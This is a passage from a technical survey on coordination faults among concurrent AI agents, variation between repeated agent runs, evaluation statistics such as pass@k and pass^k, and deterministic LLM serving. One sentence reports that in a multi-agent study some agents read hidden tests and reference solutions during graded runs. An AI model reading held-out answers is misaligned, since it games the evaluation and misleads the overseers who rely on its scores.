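*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same tasks under the same conditions, which neither company did. It used ten pairs of tasks chosen so that two agents would interfere with each other.

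One pair ran on a live cluster of servers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services, using whatever version it was running. A listed the faulty services before the copy existed. B read the version number at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds, and A repaired the original at 8.2 seconds.

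Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version and would have started serving customers at the next release. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the right version. The two agents never wrote to the same object, so assigning each its own objects to change would not have helped. They could not have worked on separate copies of the cluster either, because nobody can fork a live cluster and merge it back later.

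Lyu and colleagues ran each pair ten times with each method. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. This figure reflects how they chose the tasks, not how often ordinary teams fail. Locks and optimistic control prevented most of the errors but gave little or no speedup from working in parallel. Locks led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, since agents tend to read widely at the start and then need to change something the other has locked. With locks, the pair finished only 1.04 times as fast as two agents working one after the other. Optimistic control discarded an average of 0.95 attempts per trial. It was slower than running the agents one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

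Their own system, CoAgent, ranks the agents by priority at launch. When an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-priority agent, which decides what to repair. If changes are made in the wrong order, the system undoes them and reapplies them in the right order. In the cluster example, B corrected its copy with a single command. Over all ten pairs, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other and used 15% more tokens. It failed in five of 100 trials, when an agent misjudged whether a notice affected its work.

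No system can undo a payment this way, so CoAgent holds such actions until every higher-priority agent has finished. If the purchasing team ranked its contract reader above its payment agent, the transfer would wait for the currency correction. A fixed ranking also gives every run the same target order instead of letting timing determine it.

These protections depend on seeing what each agent reads. *S-Bus* (2026) describes software that applies optimistic control to agents' shared data, and reports no corruption in 884,110 writes. But the software's formal guarantees cover only the reads it can observe, and Lyu and colleagues note that it could not observe 74% of reads in one coding workload.

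### Concurrency faults in theory and in real frameworks

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, defines five faults that can occur when agents share data and tools. The most basic is stale generation, which Khan illustrates with a constructed example. A flight-booking agent reads the travel date, 14 June, from a shared record. While it drafts the reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June.

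In the formal definition, agent i reads an item at time rᵢ and writes its result at time wᵢ, while another agent j changes the item at time wⱼ. The fault occurs if

rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ

and the value that agent i read differs from the one agent j wrote. The purchasing team could run into all five faults.

| Fault | In the purchasing team |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | The payment agent uses a currency that the contract reader has since corrected. |
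| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a currency converter, but the operator removes it before the call. |
| Causal cascade | The system cancels the price checker's approval, but a payment that relied on it stands. |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent asks to record an approval and then send a payment, but the payment goes first. |
| Split view | Two agents read the same invoice from two database copies, one of them out of date. |

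Khan produced an example of each of the first four faults with a model checker, a program that explores the possible orders of events in a very small system. Split view needs more than one copy of the data, so Khan analyzed it separately. A proof tool then verified the programs that check recorded runs for the first four faults. The detector for causal cascades tests a looser condition than the definition, so it can raise false alarms.

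Of the five, tool-effect reordering has the clearest evidence from a real framework. LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has a standard component that starts all the tool calls from one model turn at the same time. Khan asked models to set up a database in five steps, the last of which opened it to live traffic. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps at once in all 30 trials, and they took effect in the wrong order in 22. In some trials, live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never had the problem.

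Khan simulated the tools' delays, so 22 in 30 is not a rate to expect in practice. The conversation history listed the results in the intended order every time, so anyone investigating a failure would need a separate record of when each action took effect.

Khan also found lost updates, a simpler fault in which one agent's write silently erases another's. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a later step overwrote a to-do list with nothing, so the list was missing at the end of the run. In Letta, which lets agents share a block of memory, four agents at a time added their next steps to a shared plan, and 18 of 24 additions were lost.

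Stale generation was much harder to find. Yang and colleagues argue that many apparent communication failures are concurrency problems. In a well-known collection of failed runs, "inter-agent misalignment" accounts for 36.9% of failures, and they trace it to stale reads and inconsistent data. Khan ran the detector on 600 runs from the same collection and found no stale generation. The software could process only 48% of the published runs, and few of those had agents reading and changing the same item. Even with these limits, much of that misalignment probably has other causes. When Khan gave agents a shared workspace modeled on a public LangGraph design, stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions.

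A stale read only sometimes changes what an agent does. Khan took cases where an agent had read an item before anyone filled it in, and asked the agent again with the value supplied. Reviewers, whose job is the closest to a price checker's, changed their decision in all 43 cases. Engineers changed theirs in 18 of 33, and editors, who wrote their text without relying on the item, in none of 100.

Prevention added less overhead in Khan's tests than in those of Lyu and colleagues. An optimistic method increased token use by about 8% in one workload and added no clear overhead in the others. Locks raised costs by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the workload with the most waiting, but hardly raised them in the others. Khan also found that the token overhead of optimistic control rises in proportion to how often agents redo their work, which helps explain why it was so high on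 tasks chosen to cause conflicts.

### Who succeeds when actions conflict

Sometimes two actions are each valid but can't both happen. Suppose the purchasing account has $10,000 left and two payment agents each try to pay a $6,000 invoice. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared five rules for settling such conflicts, using simulated agents that compete for places on a grid. The rules were to reject every competing action, accept actions in the order they arrived, or give priority by fixed identity number, random ticket or rotating turn.

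The tests covered eight situations with six agents each, and tried all 720 orders in which the agents' responses could arrive. With first come, first served, one contest had four different outcomes depending only on arrival order. Each of the other rules gave the same final positions in every order, as long as the tickets or turns stayed the same. In the case of the two invoices, first come, first served would mean that the supplier whose agent had the faster server got paid.

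Rejecting every competing action removes that dependence, but often nothing gets done. When six agents had to pass through a doorway, only 31.25% reached their goal under this rule, compared with 90.28% under random tickets and 89.58% under first come, first served. In another task, where four agents had to visit the same spot and return, none finished under rejection, while all finished under every other rule. The drawback of first come, first served is therefore unpredictability rather than low output.

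Fixed numbers did slightly better still, at 91.67%, but they can favor the same agents every time. Random tickets avoid that, and an investigator can reproduce the result if the system saves the draw. Under any of the priority rules, the manufacturer could explain why one supplier got its money first, although the other supplier may not accept a lower number as a good reason.

The agents in these trials followed a script. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 earlier runs with language models, but found no valid contest for the same place among the 5,379 actions they could analyze. A scripted agent that loses a contest plans its route again, but a language model whose payment fails might wait, report the problem or split the invoice into two smaller payments.

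## Measuring how much repeated runs differ

The finance manager's rerun paid the right sum, so the purchasing team can give two different results from the same invoice. One rerun doesn't show how often each result occurs. If the team misreads the currency in 3% of runs, there is about a 74% chance that ten reruns will all succeed. The manager would need 99 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

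### Setting up the repetition

The tester first holds the configuration constant, including the exact model version, the harness, the instructions, the tools, the temperature, and the limits on steps and agents. The tester also resets files, accounts and saved notes to the same state before each run, so that earlier runs don't affect later ones.

The next choice is whether to compare the runs' outcomes, sequences of actions, action arguments or text. Text differs most between runs but usually matters least. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examined a company's document-search system and found that the system's answers varied in wording but stayed similar in meaning.

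The tester then repeats the run and reports the spread. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends publishing every run's score, along with the mean and the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical run falls from the mean. Publishing only the best run shows only the luckiest result. The guide also warns against using the spread from someone else's test, because the spread depends on the combination of model, tasks and test setup.

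Rabanser and colleagues point out that agent benchmarks typically cover many tasks but report a score from a single run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead ran each setup 52 times on a single coding task and used a graded score rather than pass or fail. This design gives a worse estimate of general ability than covering many tasks would, but it shows the range of results one task can produce, which is closer to what the manager wants to know about the Hong Kong invoice.

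### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarize repeated successes and failures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a task has c successes in m runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

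Suppose the purchasing team handles an invoice correctly in 6 of 10 runs. The ten runs form 45 possible pairs. Both runs failed in 6 of these pairs, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 0.87. Both succeeded in 15 pairs, so pass^2 is 15/45, or 0.33. Squaring the success rate would give 0.36, but this method gives slightly too high an estimate on average when the rate comes from only ten runs.

With several tasks, the tester calculates each measure per task and then averages the results. For example, one team might always pay the first of two invoices correctly and never the second, while another gets each right half the time. Both teams have a success rate of 0.5. For the first team, pass@2 and pass^2 are also 0.5, but for the second they are 0.75 and 0.25. A wide gap between the two measures is a sign that chance decides many of the outcomes.

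Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent repeated runs are with (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Six successes in ten runs give 0.04. A team that pays every invoice wrongly would also score 1, so the score is of little use without the success rate.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

The largest study of this kind is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). The researchers tested three open models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two harnesses, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for a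 total of 60,000 attempts.

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, averaged 31.4%, but single runs scored from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who got the lowest score first and the highest score later could report a 3.6-point improvement without having changed anything. The standard deviations were smaller, from 0.7 to 1.8 points, because the range over ten runs normally covers about three standard deviations.

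Half of the configurations used a temperature of 0, at which the software always picks the most likely token. Runs can still differ at this setting because tiny numerical differences in the computation can change which token is most likely. The spread was no smaller at temperature 0 than at the recommended setting for any of the six combinations of model and harness. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent scored 20.4% at temperature 0, 11 points lower than at the recommended setting, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures.

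Repeated runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent diverged early, with the first differing token at a median position of 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and 56 at a temperature of 0. In one case at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a problem in Django, a web framework, matched for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file, and later put its new code in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched a whole directory, and solved the problem.

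A trivial difference between runs can grow, as in the Django case, but most such differences must be harmless. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, yet Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass^5 of 49%, meaning that five out of five runs could be expected to succeed on about half the tasks.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% all five times (pass^5). If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, those last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%, so there must be many tasks that this agent nearly always or nearly never solves. On about 37% of tasks, it succeeded on some of the five attempts and failed on others.

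These models are well behind the best of late 2026. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each, with a mean score of 90.8% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. In a variant with faster input and output, 40 tasks earned full credit in all five runs, five never did, and five did in some runs but not others. On long web-development projects scored from 0 to 1, *EvoWeb* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.004 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. These standard deviations are rough because each is based on three runs.

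Newer models are not always more consistent, though. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs may differ more.

### Comparing the actions

Outcomes reveal little about how a run reached them. Yagubyan defines two measures for comparing the actions. Tool-sequence similarity starts from the edit distance between two runs, the smallest number of tool names someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. For each pair of runs it is

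1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer sequence)

and the tester averages this over all pairs. If one run opens the invoice, reads the contract, converts the currency and pays, and another skips the contract, the edit distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

Argument consistency compares the calls at the same step of two runs. It is the number of argument values the two calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. Suppose each run records an invoice number, an amount and a currency, and only the currency differs. The calls share two of four distinct values, so their consistency is 0.5. This score doesn't reflect how much money the difference is worth, which in this case is 68,000 dollars.

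Over 1,140 traces, tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Part of that gap arises because argument consistency compares calls by position. In the example where one run skips reading the contract, each of its later calls moves up one place, so its currency conversion is compared with the other run's contract reading, and its payment with the other run's currency conversion. Argument consistency would fall to about a third even if the three calls that both runs made had identical arguments.

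Similar sequences tended to go with correct results. In the half of the cases with higher similarity, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. A vague or difficult task could cause both varied actions and mistakes, so making an agent more repetitive might not make it more accurate. Yagubyan's deliberately ambiguous tasks lowered both measures, with argument consistency at 0.52 compared with 0.72 for clear tasks.

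Because 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps, Yagubyan proposes monitoring only those steps against a reference run. This would require little monitoring, but it would miss the purchasing team's error at step 12. The models tested are also old by late 2026: four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3. Agents using the newer models that Rabanser and colleagues tested chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more.

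### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of cases where two systems are equally good (the significance level) and should detect a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time (the power). If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference, the number of runs needed for each system is about

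n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4 runs per system, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Because δ is squared, detecting a difference one third as large takes nine times as many runs. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36,000 attempts across the two systems.

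The formula treats the standard deviation as known. If it has to be estimated from the same few runs, about six runs are needed instead of four. The calculation also doesn't cover the choice of tasks. Repeating the same 500 problems gives a more precise score on those problems, but a different 500 might favor the other system.

Comparing teams that rarely fail requires far larger samples. To distinguish a purchasing team that pays 97% of invoices correctly from one that pays 99% correctly, at the same significance level and power, the manufacturer would need to test each team on about 760 invoices.

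### Repeated runs of whole teams

Both the 60,000-run study and Yagubyan's tested single agents. Measurements of teams are fewer, and most involve short tasks or only three runs. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, ran a team three times on 100 database questions at temperature 0. With the model DeepSeek-3.2, the team answered 60, 60 and 64 questions correctly, although 22 questions changed between right and wrong across the runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, only seven did.

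*CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows how such variation can mislead someone who is deciding which agents a team needs. One agent in its medical team ranks possible diagnoses, and others then check and explain them. The researchers removed the later agents one at a time and reran the team on 624 patients. Those agents could not affect the ranking, yet the share of patients whose correct diagnosis was ranked first changed by up to 2.4 points, because every rerun called the diagnosing agent again. Someone who didn't know this would conclude from the 2.4-point change that the agent writing the explanations made the diagnoses worse.

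*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports trials on longer work. Teams of GPT-5.6 agents received a working program without its source code and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. They used between 44 and 140 tool calls per task, depending on their instructions, while a single agent used about 20. The researchers ran each team three times on 200 tasks. In teams whose lead agent waited for its workers, the number of times the lead handed out work, totaled over all 200 tasks, changed by at most 3% between runs with the same instructions. That total can stay steady even if the number for each task changes a lot, so it gives little assurance to a customer who needs one particular program rebuilt.

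Some teams also change their own design. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) describes a method called Meta-Team, in which agents revise the team after reflecting on earlier work. Repeating the whole process three times produced three different teams, and their scores had standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.4 points. On a coding benchmark, Meta-Team beat an unchanging team by 10.4 points, far more than chance would explain. Its 2.7-point lead over a rival method on a test of general assistants could easily be luck, since each method had only three runs and the spreads were about 2 points.

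The way a team coordinates can vary between runs even when its score doesn't. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded the messages and file operations in 1,902 runs with up to 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, usually ten runs per configuration. They collected many configurations twice, over overlapping periods and with identical prompts. In a task where each agent owned consecutive steps of a calculation, messaging grew with team size in almost the same way both times. But the two collections gave incompatible growth rates for a task where each agent held a different part of a specification and the team had to piece it together, so ten runs per configuration can be too few to describe how a team organizes itself.

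Repeated runs also revealed a consistent failure. When eight agents each owned one step of an invoice calculation, the team failed all ten times over whether to round at every step or only at the end. A single failed run could have looked like bad luck. The agents discussed rounding in every run, but the decision involved two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it. The study's success rates call for some caution because agents in the main runs could access the hidden tests and the reference solution, and some read them. The message counts don't depend on the grading in the same way.

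Agents that react to one another can magnify small differences. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models manage a simulated supply chain, and the main measure is how much each company's orders exaggerate swings in customer demand. Two rounds of an experiment on the effect of a fire used identical prompts, seeds and settings, but the factory's figure for one seed rose from 6.9 in the first round to 113.4 in the second. The fire made almost no difference to the factory's exaggeration in the first round but appeared to multiply it by about six in the second.

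In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models, again as single agents, on tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. For the four strongest models, the variance of the results was 2.4 to 2.6 times as high on the longer tasks, which the researchers interpret as a sign of capability. Much of this increase follows from the lower success rates, because a pass-or-fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% to 83.2%, which alone would multiply the variance by 2.2, compared with the 2.5 they measured.

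None of these studies repeats a project that lasts for days or weeks. Ten more runs of Anthropic's compiler project would cost about $200,000 at the original price, and the results would describe only one task and one model.

### When variation is useful

Variation between runs is a defect when a team is making a payment, but in a search it gives the team more than one chance to find something. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 configurations and found that counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeded raised scores by up to 24.9 points over a single attempt. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve scientific machine-learning systems. On one problem, the main gain required a new way of stating the training objective, which the agent found in only two of four runs. Gains from ordinary engineering, such as a stronger base model, varied less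 from run to run.

Retries help only if someone can recognize the successful attempt. Pass@k counts a task as solved even when four of five answers are wrong and nobody can tell which one is right. Programmers can often run tests to choose between attempts. The manufacturer has no such test for the meaning of "$78,000", although if two price checks disagreed, a person would at least have a reason to investigate.

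Attempts by different agents may find more than repeated attempts by one. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) measures this for two coding agents with three runs each. If they solve a task c₁ and c₂ times, the chance that one run from each includes a success is

1 − (3 − c₁)(3 − c₂) / 9

Suppose one agent always solves task A and never task B, and another always solves B and never A. Running either agent twice solves only one of the tasks, while running each once solves both.

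The same reasoning applies when choosing between a team and a single agent. Samway and colleagues found that teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. If a reliable test can pick the best attempt, a team that costs five times as much needs to beat the best of five attempts by the single agent, not just its average.

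## Reducing the variation between runs

Five sources of variation can lead the purchasing team to treat the same invoice differently from one run to the next: random token selection, differences in the server's arithmetic, model updates, changes in tools and websites, and the agents' own decisions about what to do next. How many of these the operator can control depends largely on whether it runs the model itself.

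| Source of variation | With a model on its own servers, the operator can | With a model rented from a provider, the operator can |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | set a seed or a temperature of 0 | do the same if the model accepts these settings, without a guarantee |
| Arithmetic on the server | turn on a deterministic mode, usually at some cost in speed | do nothing |
| Updates to the model | keep the same files | name a fixed version until the provider retires it |
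| Tools and websites | use saved results in tests | use saved results in tests |
| Agents' decisions | constrain the workflow | constrain the workflow |

If the first four never changed, a single agent's decisions wouldn't change either, because they are model output computed from the same input. A team's parallel agents would also need to act in the same order. In live work some input nearly always changes, so the agents' decisions have to be limited separately.

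### Rounding and the order of addition

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice of tokens, and fixing the seed makes that choice repeatable. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the manual for a widely used program that serves open models, recommends using several seeds to get different responses to one prompt that the operator can regenerate later. But on an ordinary server, neither setting is enough to make the output repeatable, because the token probabilities for the same prompt can change slightly from one request to the next.

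The cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000 again. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with the numbers that real computers use:

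(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The lab, an AI company, also added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

Generating text on a graphics processor (GPU) normally uses no operation whose result depends on which of the GPU's many parallel cores finishes first. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit. The lab therefore ruled out a common explanation for varying output, that the order in which cores finish changes the order of addition.

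Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which numbers are added. With a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals. The change in order sometimes changes the last digits of the result. Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment, which a customer cannot see or control.

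Batching requests differently usually changes a model's token probabilities too little to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, the change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different word. In *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model answered 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches that varied with the load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs hardly matched at all after it.

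If the price checker gives US and Hong Kong dollars almost equal probability, the number of other people using the same server could determine which currency it picks.

### A thousand identical requests

Batch-invariant computation removes the effect of batch size. It requires each kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, to add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. In a typical model, only normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (which relates each token to the ones before it) need new kernels, because only they add up long lists of numbers.

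Attention is the hardest of the three, because its lists grow with the text. Standard software decides how many parts to split a list into based on how much work the GPU has, so 1,000 entries might become four parts of 250. Thinking Machines Lab's method uses parts of a fixed size instead, so the same list always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232, even if some cores are idle.

To test the batch-invariant kernels, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. With standard kernels, it got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

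The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

Runs that produce different text often reach the same final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load and a temperature of 0. With standard settings, one model's text changed with the load on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. The other model's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points, so the load mostly affected which problems a model got wrong rather than how many.

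### Deterministic serving in 2026

SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, each have a deterministic mode based on the lab's idea, and an operator can turn it on with a single setting. vLLM's manual, *Batch Invariance*, describes its mode as still in beta and lists the models on which the developers have verified it.

That list is worth checking, because vLLM's mode can fail on models that are not on it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared, bit by bit, all the scores a model computes for the next token while varying the batch and the way the server processed the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, which is on vLLM's list, vLLM's mode produced identical scores in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on the list, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every kind of test.

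SGLang's mode also failed a consistency check with Llama when it used one of its attention programs. The scores a server computes while writing a text should equal those it computes when it receives the same text as a prompt, but they matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons. With a different attention program, they matched in all 384. An investigator who feeds a recorded conversation back to the model relies on these scores being equal.

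Qin and colleagues also built their own server, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and memory management can't affect the scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. They point out that a deterministic server can still give the wrong output every time.

Much of the recent work tries to reduce the slowdown that deterministic output causes. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels and then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the server discards the text from that point and continues from the last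 matching token. Customers receive only checked text. More than half of the requests need no correction, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check.

*CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations can cut a server's output by up to 74%. It, too, keeps the standard kernels, but it pads the batches to the same size.

Xin and colleagues built Detent, a system that reduces the variation with less slowdown than the built-in modes. Many fast kernels already add in a fixed order, and the variation comes from the server's choice among them, which depends on the batch. Detent fixes the few values that affect this choice and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes. The largest ratios came from overloaded servers with growing queues, but in two cases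 where the researchers reduced the load to prevent this, the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Detent.

In most of their tests, Detent also beat LLM-42, even when LLM-42 had to make only 2% of requests deterministic. But Detent depends on the traffic forecast. With settings tuned for chat, one model took over four times as long per token on long documents as it did with the right settings. Detent's outputs also match only on the same kind of hardware with the same settings, so a supplier checking the manufacturer's run would need the same setup.

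### What providers offer

Companies that rent out models promise much less. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a seed that works on a "best effort" basis and a fingerprint that identifies the server's configuration, which may change a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint match, outputs will "mostly" be identical. OpenAI may be withdrawing the seed, however. A user in the developer forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the company has deprecated it in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

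LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, documents a similar best-effort seed for Google's models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and its *Reproducible output* says that some variation is "not uncommon" even with the same seed and fingerprint. In its example, two stories about the birth of the universe, written with the same seed, share a sentence about a tiny point of light and then differ.

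Some recent models don't accept a temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, notes that Anthropic removed the sampling settings from Claude Opus 4.7. The *anthropic_utils* code in Griptape, another agent toolkit, applies the same rule to every later Opus and to Sonnet 5.0 and later.

None of these settings guarantees identical text, so an operator that needs it has to run an open model on hardware it controls. That may be a poor choice for the purchasing team, because a stronger rented model that occasionally rephrases its reports could well make fewer payment errors than a weaker open model that repeats itself exactly.

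### Model updates and changing tools

Operators can control model updates more easily than arithmetic, provided they avoid names that point to whichever model is newest. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved the name "chat-latest" to a new version on November 24, 2026, and will keep moving it regularly. OpenAI recommends other models for business use. If an operator had built its purchasing team on "chat-latest", the team's price checker would have run on a different model from that day on, even though the operator had changed nothing.

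A fixed version doesn't stay available forever. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives a launch date of April 16, 2026, and guarantees the model's availability on Amazon's cloud service only until April 16, 2027. If a dispute over the payment lasted past that date, a rerun with the original model might be impossible.

Tools and websites change even when the model doesn't. Deterministic serving doesn't prevent the resulting variation, because it repeats an output only when the input is the same. An operator can't stop a supplier's website from changing, but it can often have the agents ask a question with a stable answer. For example, a team converting an invoice into another currency should get the same number next year if it uses the exchange rate on the invoice date instead of the current rate.

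### Fixing the order of steps

The harness can limit the agents' decisions by prescribing the order of the steps and allowing only one tool per step. It can also check each output against a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the type of each.

A schema for payments might require a three-letter currency code. The price checker then couldn't pass on a bare "$78,000", but the error at step 12 would still get through because "USD" fits the schema as well as "HKD" does. Requiring a quotation from the invoice or contract that establishes the currency would be more effective, because the checker would have to look for that text and might find that the invoice doesn't state the currency.

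Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested how much such constraints help on two tasks, each with four steps in a fixed order. One task was to calculate the expected losses on 12 loans, four of which had deliberately invalid data. The other was to classify the ten clauses of a contract by keyword. Two fairly small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, did each task 100 times without constraints and 100 times in a harness that enforced the order of the steps, forced the choice of tool, checked the outputs and allowed a limited number of retries.

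Dhage then added a requirement that the agent submit its plan as a structured list of steps and tools before using any tool. The harness compared the list with the permitted sequence and prompted the agent again if the list didn't conform. Each model did each task another 100 times under this rule. The main measure was the share of runs whose entire trace, including the plan, matched the most common trace exactly.

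| Task and model | No constraints | First harness | Harness with plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first harness made exact repetition significantly less common in two of the four cases. Dhage traced this to the wording of the plans. The tools, the order of steps and the final outputs were already almost the same in every successful run. But agents could describe a step as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another, and the measure counted that as a mismatch.

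The plan check removed differences in wording partly because, once a plan passed, the harness logged the approved list of steps instead of the agent's own text. The jump from 38% to 100% therefore comes mostly from the change in logging. It is little evidence that the agents acted more consistently, since their actions were already consistent. The two loan runs that still didn't match were real failures, in which Qwen didn't call the required tool even after retries.

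The constraints did not reduce task success, which was at least 97% without the plan check and at least 98% with it. Runs with the full harness used 15 to 17% fewer tokens than unconstrained runs. Qwen ran 14 to 25% faster with the harness, but Gemma ran 41 to 47% slower, possibly because it needed more attempts to produce a valid plan.

These tasks had only one correct path, so the harness could not have suppressed any useful initiative. The results are encouraging for routine invoices, but they are little evidence of how the harness would affect the handling of the Hong Kong invoice, where the right response might not be in the standard procedure.

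### Recomputing only what changed

Another way to reduce variation is to avoid rerunning steps unnecessarily. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, represent a project as a graph in which each step declares which earlier results it uses. The system saves every step's output under an identifier:

kᵥ = h(σᵥ, xᵥ, {kᵤ})

Here σᵥ is the specification of step v, xᵥ is a fingerprint of its inputs, and the kᵤ are the identifiers of the steps it directly depends on. The function h combines them into one code. The system reuses the saved output if this code is unchanged, and otherwise reruns the step and every step that depends on it.

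A graph can rerun only the steps affected by a change, whereas relaunching a workflow in Claude Code reruns every agent that started after the first one that failed or changed. If the manufacturer updated the contract, a graph could rerun the contract reader and the steps that use its findings while keeping the price checker's result.

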